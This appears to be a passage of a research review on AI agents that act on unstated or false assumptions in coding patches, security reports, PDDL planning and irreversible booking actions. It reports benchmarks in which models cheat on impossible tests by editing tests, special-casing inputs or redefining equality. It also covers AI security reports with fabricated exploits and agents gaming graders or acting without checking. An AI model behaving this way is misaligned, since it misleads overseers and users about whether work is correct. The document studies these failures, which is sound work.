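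*OmniCode* (2026) lists common kinds of bad patch, including changes to the wrong part of a program and partial fixes, such as one that repairs JSON output but leaves XML output broken. That fix is correct only if nobody uses XML. It could count as an added assumption or an unfinished job, depending on whether any user would accept that condition.

An agent can also assume something false about the existing code. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 400 runs by four open-weight models and compared the claims in each agent's written reasoning with the task and the code. In one run, the agent claimed that the program already handled every numbered email field in a list, when it handled only the first two. The patch would have worked if the claim had been true, and the agent could have checked it by reading the code.

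Of 188 incorrect patches in the study, 127 traced to at least one false claim by the agent. The agents were wrong in 5.5% of their claims about requirements and 13.5% of their claims about existing code. When the researchers replayed a run and corrected a harmful claim just before submission, the agent fixed the linked defect 89.0% of the time. Only 11.5% of these corrections led to the whole task passing, because other defects remained or the tests didn't cover the repaired behavior.

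The researchers had the advantage of knowing which claim to correct. An average run contained 191 checkable claims, at least 9.6% of them false, and 96.7% of the successful runs contained at least one false claim. Only about one in 26 false claims in the failed runs led to a defect. Listing all of an agent's false assumptions would therefore make the few that cause defects hard to find.

An unnoticed assumption also affects later work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents chains of 20 coding requests, each building on the code left by the one before. On average, the agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of the chains. They declared a request done once their own tests passed. A request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from working code. When asked whether a finished implementation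 was correct, models were right 53% of the time. Telling the agents once after each failed request that verification had failed, and giving them one chance to repair the code, raised chain completion to 59%.

Mistakes of every kind broke these chains, but an agent's own tests are especially bad at catching its own assumptions. An agent that assumes `average([])` should return 0 will write a test that checks for 0, and the next agent may build a report on the function that treats 0 as a real average when it means "no data".

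### Tests that contradict the specification

Researchers have also given agents tasks that nobody can solve honestly. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems. In the "one-off" version, a model changed the expected result of one test, which might then require f(2) = 5 where the description implies 4. In the "conflicting" version, the model kept the original test and added one that contradicted it. The researchers discarded any altered SWE-bench task that the original fix or an empty patch could pass.

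The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. Their instructions were to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass counted as cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, 54% of the conflicting ones and 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Agents edited the tests, wrote special cases for the tested inputs, redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded, or counted calls so that the same input could give two different answers.

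Newer models still do this. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026, cheated on 81% of SWE-bench tasks with tests corrupted in a similar way. The two studies used different sets of corrupted tests, so their figures don't show whether cheating has become more common.

ImpossibleBench provides good evidence about cheating but little about added assumptions. Suppose a test requires 7 to be classified as not prime, and the agent adds a line that returns `False` for 7. No condition compatible with the task makes that line correct. The agent might be assuming that the test reflects a later decision by the developers. That can be a fair guess in a real project, but the instructions here ruled it out. The patch to `average`, by contrast, follows the instructions, passes the tests, and works for every caller that treats missing data as zero. An agent could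 write that patch and still get a perfect score of 0% on ImpossibleBench.

Some of the remedies don't carry over either. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, though the agents then did worse on the original tasks. Hiding the tests wouldn't help with `average`, because an agent can return 0 without seeing them. Strict instructions cut GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks from 92% to 1%, but they tell agents to look for faulty tests, and the tests for `average` are incomplete rather than faulty.

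A more promising remedy is to let the agent flag a task for a human and end the run. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. An agent repairing `average` could use the same option to ask what the function should return for an empty list. But it would first have to notice the question, which is harder when every test passes than when a contradictory test produces a failure it has to deal with.

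### When the task is at fault

If nobody said what `average([])` should return, the agent arguably did nothing wrong, since any patch has to assume something. This defense is often fair, because many coding tasks leave out a detail that their own tests check.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used two families of models to check SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks, for tests that might reject a correct patch. For each suspicious test, an agent had to write a patch that followed the description but differed from the reference in the disputed detail. Of 2,265 tasks, 1,091 (48%) had a test judged unfair in this way, though the two families disagreed about 128 of them. Of 588 attempts to repair a task by stating the missing requirement, only 184 gave no hint of the solution and passed a second audit.

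Human review doesn't eliminate tasks that accept wrong patches. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* put 731 tasks through three rounds of repair, and in the last round alone engineers fixed 68 and discarded 89. Rajan then sampled 100 of the remaining tasks and found that 23 still accepted a wrong patch.

*What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) draws on months of writing and reviewing tasks for Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work. One flaw it describes is a reference solution that relies on knowledge missing from the instructions. For example, a task writer plants typos in a set of invoices, then writes a solution that matches names by counting the letters that differ. The solution works because the same person chose the typos and the method, and it would fail on other, equally realistic typos. Bercovich wants a reference solution to run commands that reveal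 the fault before it applies the fix. If it goes straight to the answer, the task may be unfair.

A second essay, Bercovich's *Good Benchmarks* (2026), gives a rough test of whether a task is well specified. Two experts read the description and each write a grader, and any solution that passes one should pass the other. For `average`, one expert might require 0 and the other `None`, so the task fails the test. If only the official grader is in doubt, the task's author can temporarily add hints and the name of the method to the instructions. If an agent still fails, that suggests a problem in the grader.

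Some unstated conditions don't need to be written down. Bercovich describes a model reviewer that called a task underspecified because a test assumed that a person was shorter than three meters, a condition the task implies. The meaning of an empty list, however, is not implied, so the agent has to choose one. Choosing 0 is not a fault, but the agent can still tell the user that it had to choose.

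### Proving a conflict before the agent starts

Biyani and Dvijotham built SpecGuard to find contradictory tasks before a coding agent gets them. One agent reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a Lean specification of the intended behavior. A second agent translates the tests into Lean. A third connects the two, and Lean checks whether any program f could satisfy both:

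¬∃ f. Spec(f) ∧ Test(f)

Suppose the description of `average` requires f([]) = `None`, but a test requires f([]) = 0. A specification that matches the description then contradicts the test, so no function can satisfy both. This is easy to prove, but it is hard to write a specification that means the same as the English description. Lean projects in mathematics have the same problem.

SpecGuard returns one of three results: conflict, no conflict, or inconclusive. Biyani and Dvijotham tried it on 349 SWE-bench tasks with corrupted tests. The highest detection rate was 72.8%, with Claude Fable 5, and the highest rate of formally proved conflicts was 51.1%, with GPT-5.6 Sol. With Sol, SpecGuard wrongly cleared 8.1% of the corrupted tasks, while a panel of five model judgments cleared 39.8%. But SpecGuard raised false alarms on 6.0% of sound tasks, compared with 2.3% for the panel.

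A proof of conflict is reliable only if the translation behind it is faithful. In a manual audit of 60 successful proofs, 52 had a faithful specification, two were weak and six were spurious. SpecGuard did less well outside the benchmark. On 22 real conflicts from recent GitHub projects, it reported nine (and proved eight of them), missed one and was inconclusive on twelve.

SpecGuard looks for contradictions, but added assumptions usually concern behavior that the description leaves out. If the issue report for `average` doesn't specify what the function should return for an empty list, a test that requires 0 doesn't contradict the report, so the right verdict is "inconclusive". In the benchmark, 51 of the 349 corrupted tests concerned behavior that the issue never specified. An inconclusive verdict can therefore be a useful warning. With Sol, holding back every inconclusive task as well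 as every detected conflict would catch about 92% of the corrupted tasks, but it would also stop about 24% of the sound ones.

### Looking for assumptions in the requirements

HiddenLens works earlier still, on the written requirements. Singh, Suman and Patidar (2026), in *HiddenLens*, define the hidden assumptions of a requirement R as

A(R) = W(R) \ E(R)

where W(R) is everything that a competent software architect would have to assume to implement R correctly, and E(R) is the part that R states. Take the requirement "The system shall process user requests quickly." The architect needs to know how many seconds count as quick, and the sentence doesn't say.

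A small language model first marks the words whose meaning seems least clear. A larger one spells out the assumption behind them and what could go wrong if it's false. The system sorts each assumption into one of six categories, such as security or performance, and offers a ranked list of possible clarifications. A human analyst picks or edits one, and the system adds it to the requirement, so the agent that later writes the code has a stated condition to meet.

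Singh and colleagues published 312 synthetic requirements with 847 labelled assumptions. In their human evaluation, 81% of the assumptions HiddenLens reported were genuine, and it found 78% of the assumptions present. They didn't test whether coding agents write better patches from the rewritten requirements.

HiddenLens might not help with `average`, because its examples mostly involve vague words such as "quickly", "securely" and "user-friendly", while "return the average of the list" sounds precise. Someone would notice the assumption only by considering an empty list and asking what the callers do with the result.

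## Security findings that assume too much about the attacker or the system

Whether a security finding is correct depends on the rest of the system, just as the safety of the patch to `average` depended on the rest of the program, but it also depends on the attacker. Someone who reports a vulnerability claims that an attacker can use a fault in a program to gain something, such as a private file or control of a machine. That claim may be true for an attacker who already has an account on the machine but false for a stranger on the internet.

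Security engineers write a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what access they start with and which protections are on. A finding then claims that if the attacker starts with access A and the system has configuration S, the attacker can gain G. A and S work like the precondition of a program. An agent that cannot break in without an account can therefore assume that the attacker has one, or even has an administrator's password, and its claim will still be true.

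### How a working demonstration can be empty

Consider an invented web service that makes small previews of uploaded pictures. It contains this code:

```python
def preview_height(width, height):
    return 100 * height // width       # crashes if width is 0

def handle_upload(picture):
    if picture.width < 1:
        return "rejected"
    return preview_height(picture.width, picture.height)
```

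An agent searches a service for vulnerabilities and reports that anyone who can edit the settings file can make the service run any command. The report is correct, but only the administrator can edit the file, and an administrator can already run any command. The finding is circular because it assumes the attacker already has the power that the flaw is supposed to give. If ordinary employees could edit the file, the same code would be a serious vulnerability.

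The agent also reports that `preview_height` crashes when the width is 0, and demonstrates the crash by calling the function directly. An attacker can only reach the function by uploading a picture, and `handle_upload` rejects any picture with a width of 0, so an attacker can't trigger the crash. The function is still worth fixing, because a programmer might later call it from somewhere that lacks the check.

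Finally, the agent produces an image that takes over the service, but only after enabling a debugging option and disabling the operating system's memory protections. If no real installation uses these settings, the finding is vacuous. If a few do, the finding is narrow, and the report should name the settings so those users can change them.

The essay *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports* describes AI tools that ignore a programming interface's threat model and invent preconditions that contradict it. "Under fabricated conditions, even correct behavior can be exploited," it warns. The essay still recommends fixing real bugs, usually as ordinary bugs, when an attacker could combine them with another common bug to do much more damage.

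### What curl counts as a vulnerability

The best-documented case is curl, a program and software library for transferring data over the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has up to 30 billion installations. The vulnerability disclosure policy published by curl lists kinds of reports that the project normally rejects, with reasons:

| What the report assumes | Why curl normally rejects it |
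|---|---|
| The attacker can trick a user into running a specially written curl command | The attacker could have the user run a much worse command instead |
| The attacker can write to the folder where curl saves files | curl cannot protect against someone with that access |
| The target runs curl's test servers, or features that exist only in debug mode | These are not meant for production use |
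| An application uses the library in a way the documentation rules out | curl guarantees security only for documented use |

Stenberg also keeps a public list, *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, which had 36 entries in November 2025. One entry is about a memory error in a server that exists only to test curl. The error would matter only if somebody ran the test server where attackers could reach it.

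Another entry is a complaint that curl discloses local files through `file://` addresses. Those addresses are meant for reading local files, and a person who can run curl on a machine can usually read the same files without it. Strangers could read files on a website's server if the website let them choose the address that curl opens there. curl's *Known Risks* warns developers to vet such addresses, which makes this the website's responsibility.

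Some bad reports are fabricated, and no assumption about the attacker or the system would make them true. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) recounts a talk in which Stenberg described a May 2025 report about HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's transfer protocol. The report included a demonstration and debugger output, but the function it named did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake.

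### Fewer invented flaws, more unlikely conditions

Stenberg (2025) reports in *Death by a thousand slops* that about 5% of the reports curl had received that year by early July described genuine vulnerabilities, down from about one in six in earlier years. About 20% of all submissions were AI slop. The other rejected reports were not identifiably AI-written, though Stenberg suspected AI in many of them.

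Three or four members of the security team each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report. If one report in 20 is genuine, the team spends 30 to 240 person-hours for each real vulnerability.

The project changed its procedures four times in 2026:

- At the end of January it closed its bug bounty, which had paid between $500 and $10,000 per vulnerability, and moved reporting from the platform HackerOne to GitHub.
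- On 1 March it returned to HackerOne, still without rewards, after Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, called the move a mistake.
- In July it took no vulnerability reports, to give the maintainers a rest.
- From 26 October it required reporters to file flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub, where anyone can comment on the assessment.

Stenberg (2026) reports in *High-Quality Chaos* that the share of reports that described genuine vulnerabilities had recovered to 15–16% by April. The project was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, and almost all of them involved AI. Ending the bounty may have helped, but AI tools were also improving, and in early February Stenberg had seen little sign that ending it made a difference.

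By autumn, invented flaws had nearly vanished. AI-assisted reports now usually describe a real fault, but they often overestimate what an attacker could do with it. Stenberg's posts and weekly emails give the results for several batches:

| Batch, 2026 | Reported | Accepted by curl as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| All reports in one week of April | 7 | 1 |
| Anthropic's model Mythos, May | 5 | 1 |
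| A security engineer's review, presumably with OpenAI models, June | 22 issues of varying severity | 1 by 12 June |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 |

The last batch, which has the most detailed breakdown, came from OSS Scanner, a service that searches important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that curl's maintainers accepted five of its 45 findings as vulnerabilities and classified 36 as "just bugs". Three weren't bugs, and one was completely wrong. So 41 of the findings (91%) identified a real problem, but the maintainers considered only 11% of the 45 to be vulnerabilities.

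Stenberg attributes many recent false alarms to AI models that try strange combinations of options until something unexpected happens. Often the combination is unlikely to appear in any real application. In other cases the unexpected result occurs every time, so a developer would notice it immediately.

The scanner's mistakes don't fully explain the 11%. It had rated 44 of the 45 findings as low severity, and the project had recently raised its requirements for calling something a low-severity vulnerability. Under the earlier standard, the project might have accepted more of the 36.

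*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes three of the four rejected findings in the Mythos batch as shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentioned. The fourth was an ordinary bug. A programmer who follows the documentation should already know how to avoid the first three. But in an email of 11 April 2026, Stenberg wrote that several recent reports had turned out to be cases of unclear documentation. If a project doesn't state clearly what users must do, a reporter can't tell which conditions the threat model allows.

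Validity rates also vary between projects and tools. *Not a Security Issue* (Nesbitt, 2026) mentions that ISC, which develops the BIND name-server software, found that 89% of the reports from one platform were false positives.

### What the more successful reporters do

AI-assisted research has also found many real flaws in curl. By November 2026, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, as many as its bounty had produced between 2019 and July 2025. Engineers at the security company Aisle, using AI tools, found 35 published vulnerabilities in about a year, more than any other group or individual had found in curl. Stenberg credits accurate, detailed findings "backed up by a team of skilled humans". Aisle's employees also helped the maintainers with repairs by writing dozens of changes to curl's code.

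A scanner can also check its findings against a project's threat model. When Nesbitt ran a couple of AI-assisted scanners on curl, they read the disclosure policy in curl's repository. One scanner found that a very long configuration file could crash the program, and built such a file to confirm it. It then filed the problem as an ordinary bug because, according to the summary Nesbitt quotes, the "trigger requires user to run curl with attacker-supplied config or args".

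Nesbitt saw fewer false alarms than in comparable runs on projects without a written policy, though the comparison was informal and includes no rates. A plausible explanation is that the policy gives a reason for each exclusion, which a scanner can apply to cases the list doesn't mention. Other projects publish similar boundaries. For example, the software platform Node.js treats data arriving over the network as untrusted, but trusts the operating system and the developer's own code.

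A project's security policy can also contain assumptions about how its software is used. curl normally doesn't count a crash caused by a malicious server as a vulnerability if the server can do nothing worse, because applications should be able to cope with a crash. That is reasonable for a program that restarts automatically, but a crash could be a serious problem for a remote device that stays off until somebody visits. A scanner that follows curl's policy will classify the flaw as an ordinary bug, so the makers of such a device need their own threat model.

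### Graders that see only a string or a crash

Maintainers can reject a finding whose conditions are unrealistic. In an automated evaluation, a program usually decides whether to accept it. One common design, called capture the flag, hides a secret string on a target machine. The agent is supposed to exploit a particular flaw to reach the string, and it passes if it submits that string. The grader only compares the submitted string with the hidden one and doesn't check how the agent got it.

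In late 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published an account of agents cheating on evaluations. According to CAISI, scoring programs have to capture what the evaluator intended, which is especially difficult when agents can run code or use the internet. In one example CAISI cites, the company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and blocking the website that hosted many of the benchmarks lowered their performance by about 15%. A published solution to a security exercise could give away the secret string in the same way.

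CAISI counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model knew it was breaking a rule. That definition also fits added assumptions. If an agent finds and uses an administrator's password in a setup file that the evaluator forgot to delete, its score no longer measures what an outside attacker could do. CAISI also notes that loopholes make comparisons unfair, because a model that sticks to the intended task may score lower than one that exploits them.

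An evaluator can learn more by replaying the agent's attack under different conditions. One replay uses a version of the target with the intended flaw repaired. Another uses the original target but gives the attacker only the access that the task allows. Three invented attacks show why both are necessary:

| How the agent got the string | Original run | Flaw repaired | Only the allowed access |
|---|---|---|---|
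| Exploited the intended flaw as a stranger | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| Read a backup copy that anyone could open | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Used a leftover administrator's password, then the flaw | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |

The attack that read the backup still works after the flaw is repaired, which shows that it never used the flaw. The attack that used the administrator's password also needs the flaw, so it fails on the repaired version just as the intended attack does, and only the replay with restricted access shows that it assumed the attacker had the password.

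Some graders look for a crash instead of a string, and a crash can be even less informative. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-D7FC4YDQ · rabbitmq-c* records a suspected memory error that Claude Opus 4.6 found in a messaging library. When a testing tool replayed the input, the program exited with code 1 and printed no diagnosis. Anthropic acknowledges that this output doesn't identify the type of crash or the function at fault. Many programs also exit with code 1 for harmless reasons, such as a missing file.

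The flaw may still be real. The analysis identifies a missing check in the library's code, and an outside security firm rated the finding high severity, one level below Claude's rating of critical. But a grader that saw only the exit code would have little reason to accept the finding.

A stricter grader could require a memory-checking tool to report the expected kind of error in the expected function. That would rule out many accidental crashes but wouldn't show that an attacker can reach the function. For example, a direct call to `preview_height(0, 50)` crashes in the expected function, but an outside attacker can't make that call.

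Like other code repairs, security patches can pass their tests by relying on an added assumption. For example, a patch that blocks only the exact file used in the original attack assumes that the attacker will never try a different one.

Stenberg's experience suggests that AI-written security patches have improved but still need human work. In the February 2026 talk that Brockmeier reports, Stenberg said such patches were never good. By November, some of the patches suggested with OSS Scanner's findings were almost exactly right. More often, a maintainer had to analyze the report and write the fix. The suggested patch for the completely wrong finding would have introduced the vulnerability that the finding warned about. Stenberg doesn't say how many of the patches were good.

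### Reproducing an attack under realistic conditions

To check a finding, a maintainer needs to know whether it works on a normal installation and what access the attacker starts with. Someone other than the reporter should then be able to reproduce it. The curl project asks reporters to prioritize vulnerabilities they can reproduce on the latest release and the current development code. When rating severity, the project considers what privileges an attacker needs and whether the victim must have built the program in a special way.

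The report of one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in years did well on these checks. Luna Tong of Anthropic found the vulnerability with OSS Scanner, the service that later produced the 45 mostly minor findings, and reported it on 15 September 2026. It affected uploads over HTTP/2, a version of the web's transfer protocol that curl uses by default on secure connections if the server accepts it. The attacker needed no account on the victim's computer, but had to control a server that the victim was uploading data to.

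Tong's report included a Docker image, a packaged software environment that let others reproduce the attack. The maintainers confirmed the vulnerability within hours and moved the next release two weeks earlier. Such demonstrations used to take reporters a lot of work, but Stenberg says producing one now takes "a prompt or two".

Rerunning an attack in the reporter's own environment also reproduces any unusual conditions there. This attack could let a server run its own code on the victim's computer, but only if the program's memory was arranged in a particular way. That arrangement varies with the version of Linux, the supporting libraries and the application using curl. Stenberg listed these conditions publicly and judged that an attempted attack on a real system would most likely just cause a crash. The curl project therefore rated the vulnerability high, because it reserves the critical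 rating for flaws that a remote stranger can easily exploit in a common configuration.

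## Plans and actions that rest on unchecked facts

A plan is a claim that the agent's steps will reach the goal from a certain starting state, much as a security finding is a claim about what an attacker could do under certain conditions. If the agent is wrong about the starting state and carries out the plan, it may cancel a stranger's flight or delete a folder that somebody needs.

### A valid plan for the wrong problem

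Classical planning is a branch of AI that describes tasks precisely enough for a computer to search for solutions. A task consists of an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. A state lists the facts that are true at one moment. Each action has preconditions, and its effects are the facts it makes true or false. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when the action is taken and the final state meets the goal.

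Researchers usually write such tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which splits each task into a domain file that describes the actions and a problem file that lists the objects, the initial facts and the goal. A program called a planner then searches for a plan, and a validator checks it. Most people describe tasks in ordinary language, so many systems have a language model write the PDDL.

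Suppose a user writes: "The robot, the box and the key are in the hall. The office door is locked. Put the box in the office." A correct domain file includes this action:

```
(:action enter-office
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (robot-in hall) (unlocked door))
  :effect (and (robot-in office) (not (robot-in hall))))
```

A correct problem file has these initial facts:

```
(:init (robot-in hall) (box-in hall) (key-in hall))
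```

PDDL treats any fact missing from the list as false, so the door counts as locked. The planner returns five steps: take the key, unlock the door, lift the box, enter the office, and put the box down.

Now suppose the model writes one more fact:

```
(:init (robot-in hall) (box-in hall) (key-in hall) (unlocked door))
```

The planner can now return a three-step plan that leaves out the key. The validator accepts the plan because it solves the problem in the file, but that problem differs from the user's, and the real robot will walk into a locked door. The same thing happens if the model leaves `(unlocked door)` out of the action's precondition. If the key is lost, the user's task is impossible, but the planner still returns a plan because of the extra fact.

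An extra initial fact can't break a plan, for much the same reason that an extra premise can't break a proof. Assume that preconditions and goals only ever require facts to be true. Write s for a state, as a set of facts. An action removes some facts D and adds others A, which turns s into (s \ D) ∪ A. If s ⊆ s′, any action that can run in s can also run in s′, and

(s \ D) ∪ A ⊆ (s′ \ D) ∪ A.

After every step, the state reached from s′ still contains the state reached from s, so a plan that works from s also works from s′. Extra facts can therefore only make a problem easier, which is why planners are much better at exposing missing facts than extra ones. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that incomplete initial facts can make a problem unsolvable, which a planner reliably reveals.

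Some systems add facts as a routine repair. *Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) describes one that chooses among 21 specialized agents, reruns the planner after each repair, and stops as soon as a plan passes validation. One of the agents infers missing initial facts from the user's description. This is often correct, since a description may imply that the robot's hand is empty without saying so. But if the description doesn't mention whether the door is locked, adding "door unlocked" may also produce a plan that passes, because the validator can't detect that the fact was assumed.

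### How often solvable problems are faithful

A planning problem is solvable if a valid plan exists, and faithful if it describes the task the user had in mind. *Planetarium* (2024), a benchmark of 145,918 problems with matching descriptions, found that 94.4% of the problem files GPT-4o wrote were solvable, but only 24.8% were correct. Its checker converts the model's file and a reference file into graphs, adds goal facts that are only implied, and tests whether the graphs match, ignoring object names.

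Newer models have nearly closed this gap on the same kind of task. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave three models the correct domain file and had them write the problem file, with up to two rounds of repair. The tests also included harder problems involving time or quantities such as fuel.

| Model | Planetarium: valid plan found | Planetarium: same task as reference | Harder problems: valid plan found | Harder problems: file matches reference |
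|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 65.0% | 26.7% | 55.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 93.2% | 100% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 96.6% | 25.0% |

The last column comes from a stricter comparison that rejects some faithful files. On Planetarium, all of Opus 4.7's files described the right task, yet only 76.7% passed this comparison. The true rate of unfaithful files on the harder problems is therefore unknown. Some mismatches still matter. If the user wants the plan that uses the least fuel and the file omits that instruction, the planner may return a wasteful plan and the validator will accept it.

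A file can also lose most of its goals and still be solvable. *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026) examined model-written files for large tasks in which some steps can run at the same time. The files scored 99% on listing the right actions, but 10% on the dependencies between them and 1% on the goals. A planner can solve such a file with a plan that skips actions the user needed.

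Training a model on the planner's verdict alone can make this worse. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. When the model was only prompted to write PDDL, 34.8% of its files were solvable and 27.1% were both solvable and faithful. After training that rewarded solvable files, the solvable share rose to 39.8%, but the share that was both solvable and faithful fell to 25.6%. The two test setups differed, so the comparison is rough. Over a third of the trained model's solvable files had changed the task, most often by weakening the goal. A different method, which also trained the model to score and repair its own files, reached 70.8% solvable and 66.3% faithful.

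A second model can review the file, but models have done poorly at this in the published tests. *Text2World* (2025) asked a model to find errors in PDDL, such as an action that unlocks a door without requiring a key. It was right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Rosa and colleagues' model reviewer agreed with a manual check on 13 of 24 files, and it approved three of the seven unfaithful files. Both tests used weaker models than today's, and 24 files is a small sample.

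### When the environment holds the facts

In all of these systems, the language model writes the facts used to check its plan. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) instead tests agents in a simulator that follows a hidden PDDL model, so they don't write those facts. An agent reads a task in plain English and can then inspect the current state or act to change it. If it tries an action whose preconditions don't hold, such as opening a locked door it assumed was unlocked, the run ends in failure.

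The best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote a complete plan in advance, but at most 40% when it acted step by step. Acting step by step should be no harder, because the agent could fetch the description, write the same plan and carry it out. It also had enough calls to inspect the state before every action. A task whose shortest plan has eight steps had a budget of 24 calls, and fetching the task, checking before each step, acting and submitting take 21. The agents mostly acted without checking the state first, and most of the failed runs ended because an action violated a precondition.

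The agents also recognized fewer than 10% of the impossible tasks as impossible. One of the four models was Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, an old and inexpensive model, so current agents may do better. Still, the experiment shows that a grader with its own record of the facts can catch an assumption that a validator would have passed.

### Gaps in an engineering request

Real requests rarely come with a hidden model of what the user meant. *From Topology-Optimization Brief to Solver-Checked Release* (Yang and Wang, 2026) studies engineering requests, where a numerical solver can produce a precise answer to a misread question. In topology optimization, a method for designing parts, the engineer specifies the space the part may occupy, where it is held, what forces act on it and how much material it may use. The solver then arranges the material so that the part bends as little as possible.

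Yang and Wang wrote 50 short requests, or briefs. Forty were complete, seven lacked a fact that would change the design, and three described problems that the agent should refuse. The agent had to turn each brief into a formal specification. Thirteen fixed rules checked the specification for faults such as a part that nothing holds in place. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol:

| What the agent could do | Right outcomes (of 50) | Wrong specifications delivered as finished | Questions asked |
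|---|---|---|---|
| Write text only, or refuse | 37 | 1 | none |
| Use tools, and assume whatever was missing | 44 | 6 | none |
| Use tools and ask questions | 50 | 0 | 59 |
| Use tools and ask only about values it had marked as assumed | 47 | 3 | 6 |

Tools helped the agent get more specifications right, but also led it to produce more wrong ones that looked finished. Without tools, it had mostly failed in ways a user would notice, by producing an invalid file or refusing. When it had tools and was told to make assumptions, it guessed a missing fact in five briefs. In a sixth brief, which had no missing facts, it added solid supports that nobody had requested.

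All six wrong specifications passed all 13 rules because the rules miss most errors of this kind. When Yang and Wang planted faults in correct specifications, the rules caught 145 of the 148 faults they were designed to catch, but only 21 of the 226 that changed what the engineer had asked for.

The six errors had very different effects. One made the part bend about 2.6 times as much under the intended load. Another left almost no material to carry that load. Three produced designs that used 3–10% more material than intended and were slightly stiffer, so an engineer who looked only at stiffness would have preferred them to the correct designs.

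Letting the agent ask questions corrected all six errors, but 45 of its 59 questions concerned briefs that Yang and Wang considered complete. Some of those questions may still have been reasonable, because nobody checked whether the brief alone answered them. The answers may also have been better than a real user's, because they came from a script that had the correct specification and supplied the missing facts when none of the agent's suggested answers fitted.

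Yang and Wang then had the agent mark the source of every value and ask only about those it had marked as assumed. The number of questions fell to six, all on incomplete briefs, but three errors came back because the agent didn't ask about some values it had marked as assumed. These marks also didn't single out the errors, since in a run without questions the agent marked values as assumed in all eight wrong specifications and in most of the right ones.

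Another model with the same tools, Claude Opus 5.5, asked only seven questions and delivered four wrong specifications. It guessed a load in two of them and mixed up units in the other two, giving forces in kilonewtons but leaving the material's stiffness in megapascals. Steel's stiffness is about 210,000 megapascals, or 210 kilonewtons per square millimetre, so this mistake makes the material a thousand times too stiff. Asking the user wouldn't have helped with the unit errors, because the brief had supplied the facts and the agent needed to check its own conversion.

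### When an agent may act on a claim

An agent that designs a bracket produces a file, which somebody can still review. An agent that cancels a booking has already changed something. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, propose a standard for such cases, based on what linguists call presupposition. If a user says "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva", the request takes for granted that exactly one reservation fits. The agent may act on a claim of this kind in three situations:

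- It has seen that the claim holds. For example, a search that lists every match returns one reservation.
- The user has settled the question, for instance by saying which reservation to cancel.
- It tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone, for instance by cancelling one reservation and reporting at once that another also matched.

In this report's terms, the agent has discharged the assumption, the user has granted it, or the agent has disclosed it in time for the user to object.

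What an agent can conclude from a search depends on the search tool. The claim "exactly one reservation fits" is settled if it is true in every situation that could have produced the search result, refuted if it is true in none, and open otherwise. If a search returns one reservation and a count of two, then two reservations fit and the claim is refuted. If the tool only ever returns the first match, one, two or more reservations could fit, so the claim stays open.

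Zhao and colleagues tested 36 earlier agents and three of the newest models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) on 16 such requests. In every case in the table, two records matched the description equally well and the action was irreversible, so the agent should not have acted without asking.

| What the search returned | Earlier agents acted | Newest models acted |
|---|---|---|
| The first match only | 79% | 93–100% |
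| The first match, and a note that others may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first match, and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

The earlier agents acted 80% of the time when only one record existed, and about as often when a second record was hidden or a note said there might be others. Many of the agents mentioned the count of two in their reasoning but still cancelled the visible reservation. When the tool gave a count, the newest models always looked up the second record and then never acted.

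But even the newest models acted when the tool gave no sign of a second record, and a better model can't solve this. An agent that sees the same information whether there is one reservation or two will act without asking first equally often in both cases. Telling it to be careful makes it act less often in both. In the experiment, such an instruction made most agents over 20 percentage points less likely to act when there was only one record and no reason to hesitate.

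A user's false claim can make agents either less or more likely to go ahead with a task. In another set of tasks, the user asked the agent to delete a folder and added "It is empty", but the tool reported one item inside. The agents that reliably acted on true claims went ahead in 28% of these cases, compared with 67% when the user made no claim about the contents. Stating the assumption apparently prompted them to check it. In the reservation tasks, however, adding "There is only one" raised the rate of going ahead from 65% to 78%, even though the tool had counted two.

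Being able to undo an action didn't lead agents to disclose their doubts either. Zhao and colleagues told 13 of the earlier agents that the action was reversible and gave them a tool to restore the record. Agents that had previously held back acted more often. Twelve of the 13 acted despite a count of two, and 11 of those 12 mentioned the doubt to the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

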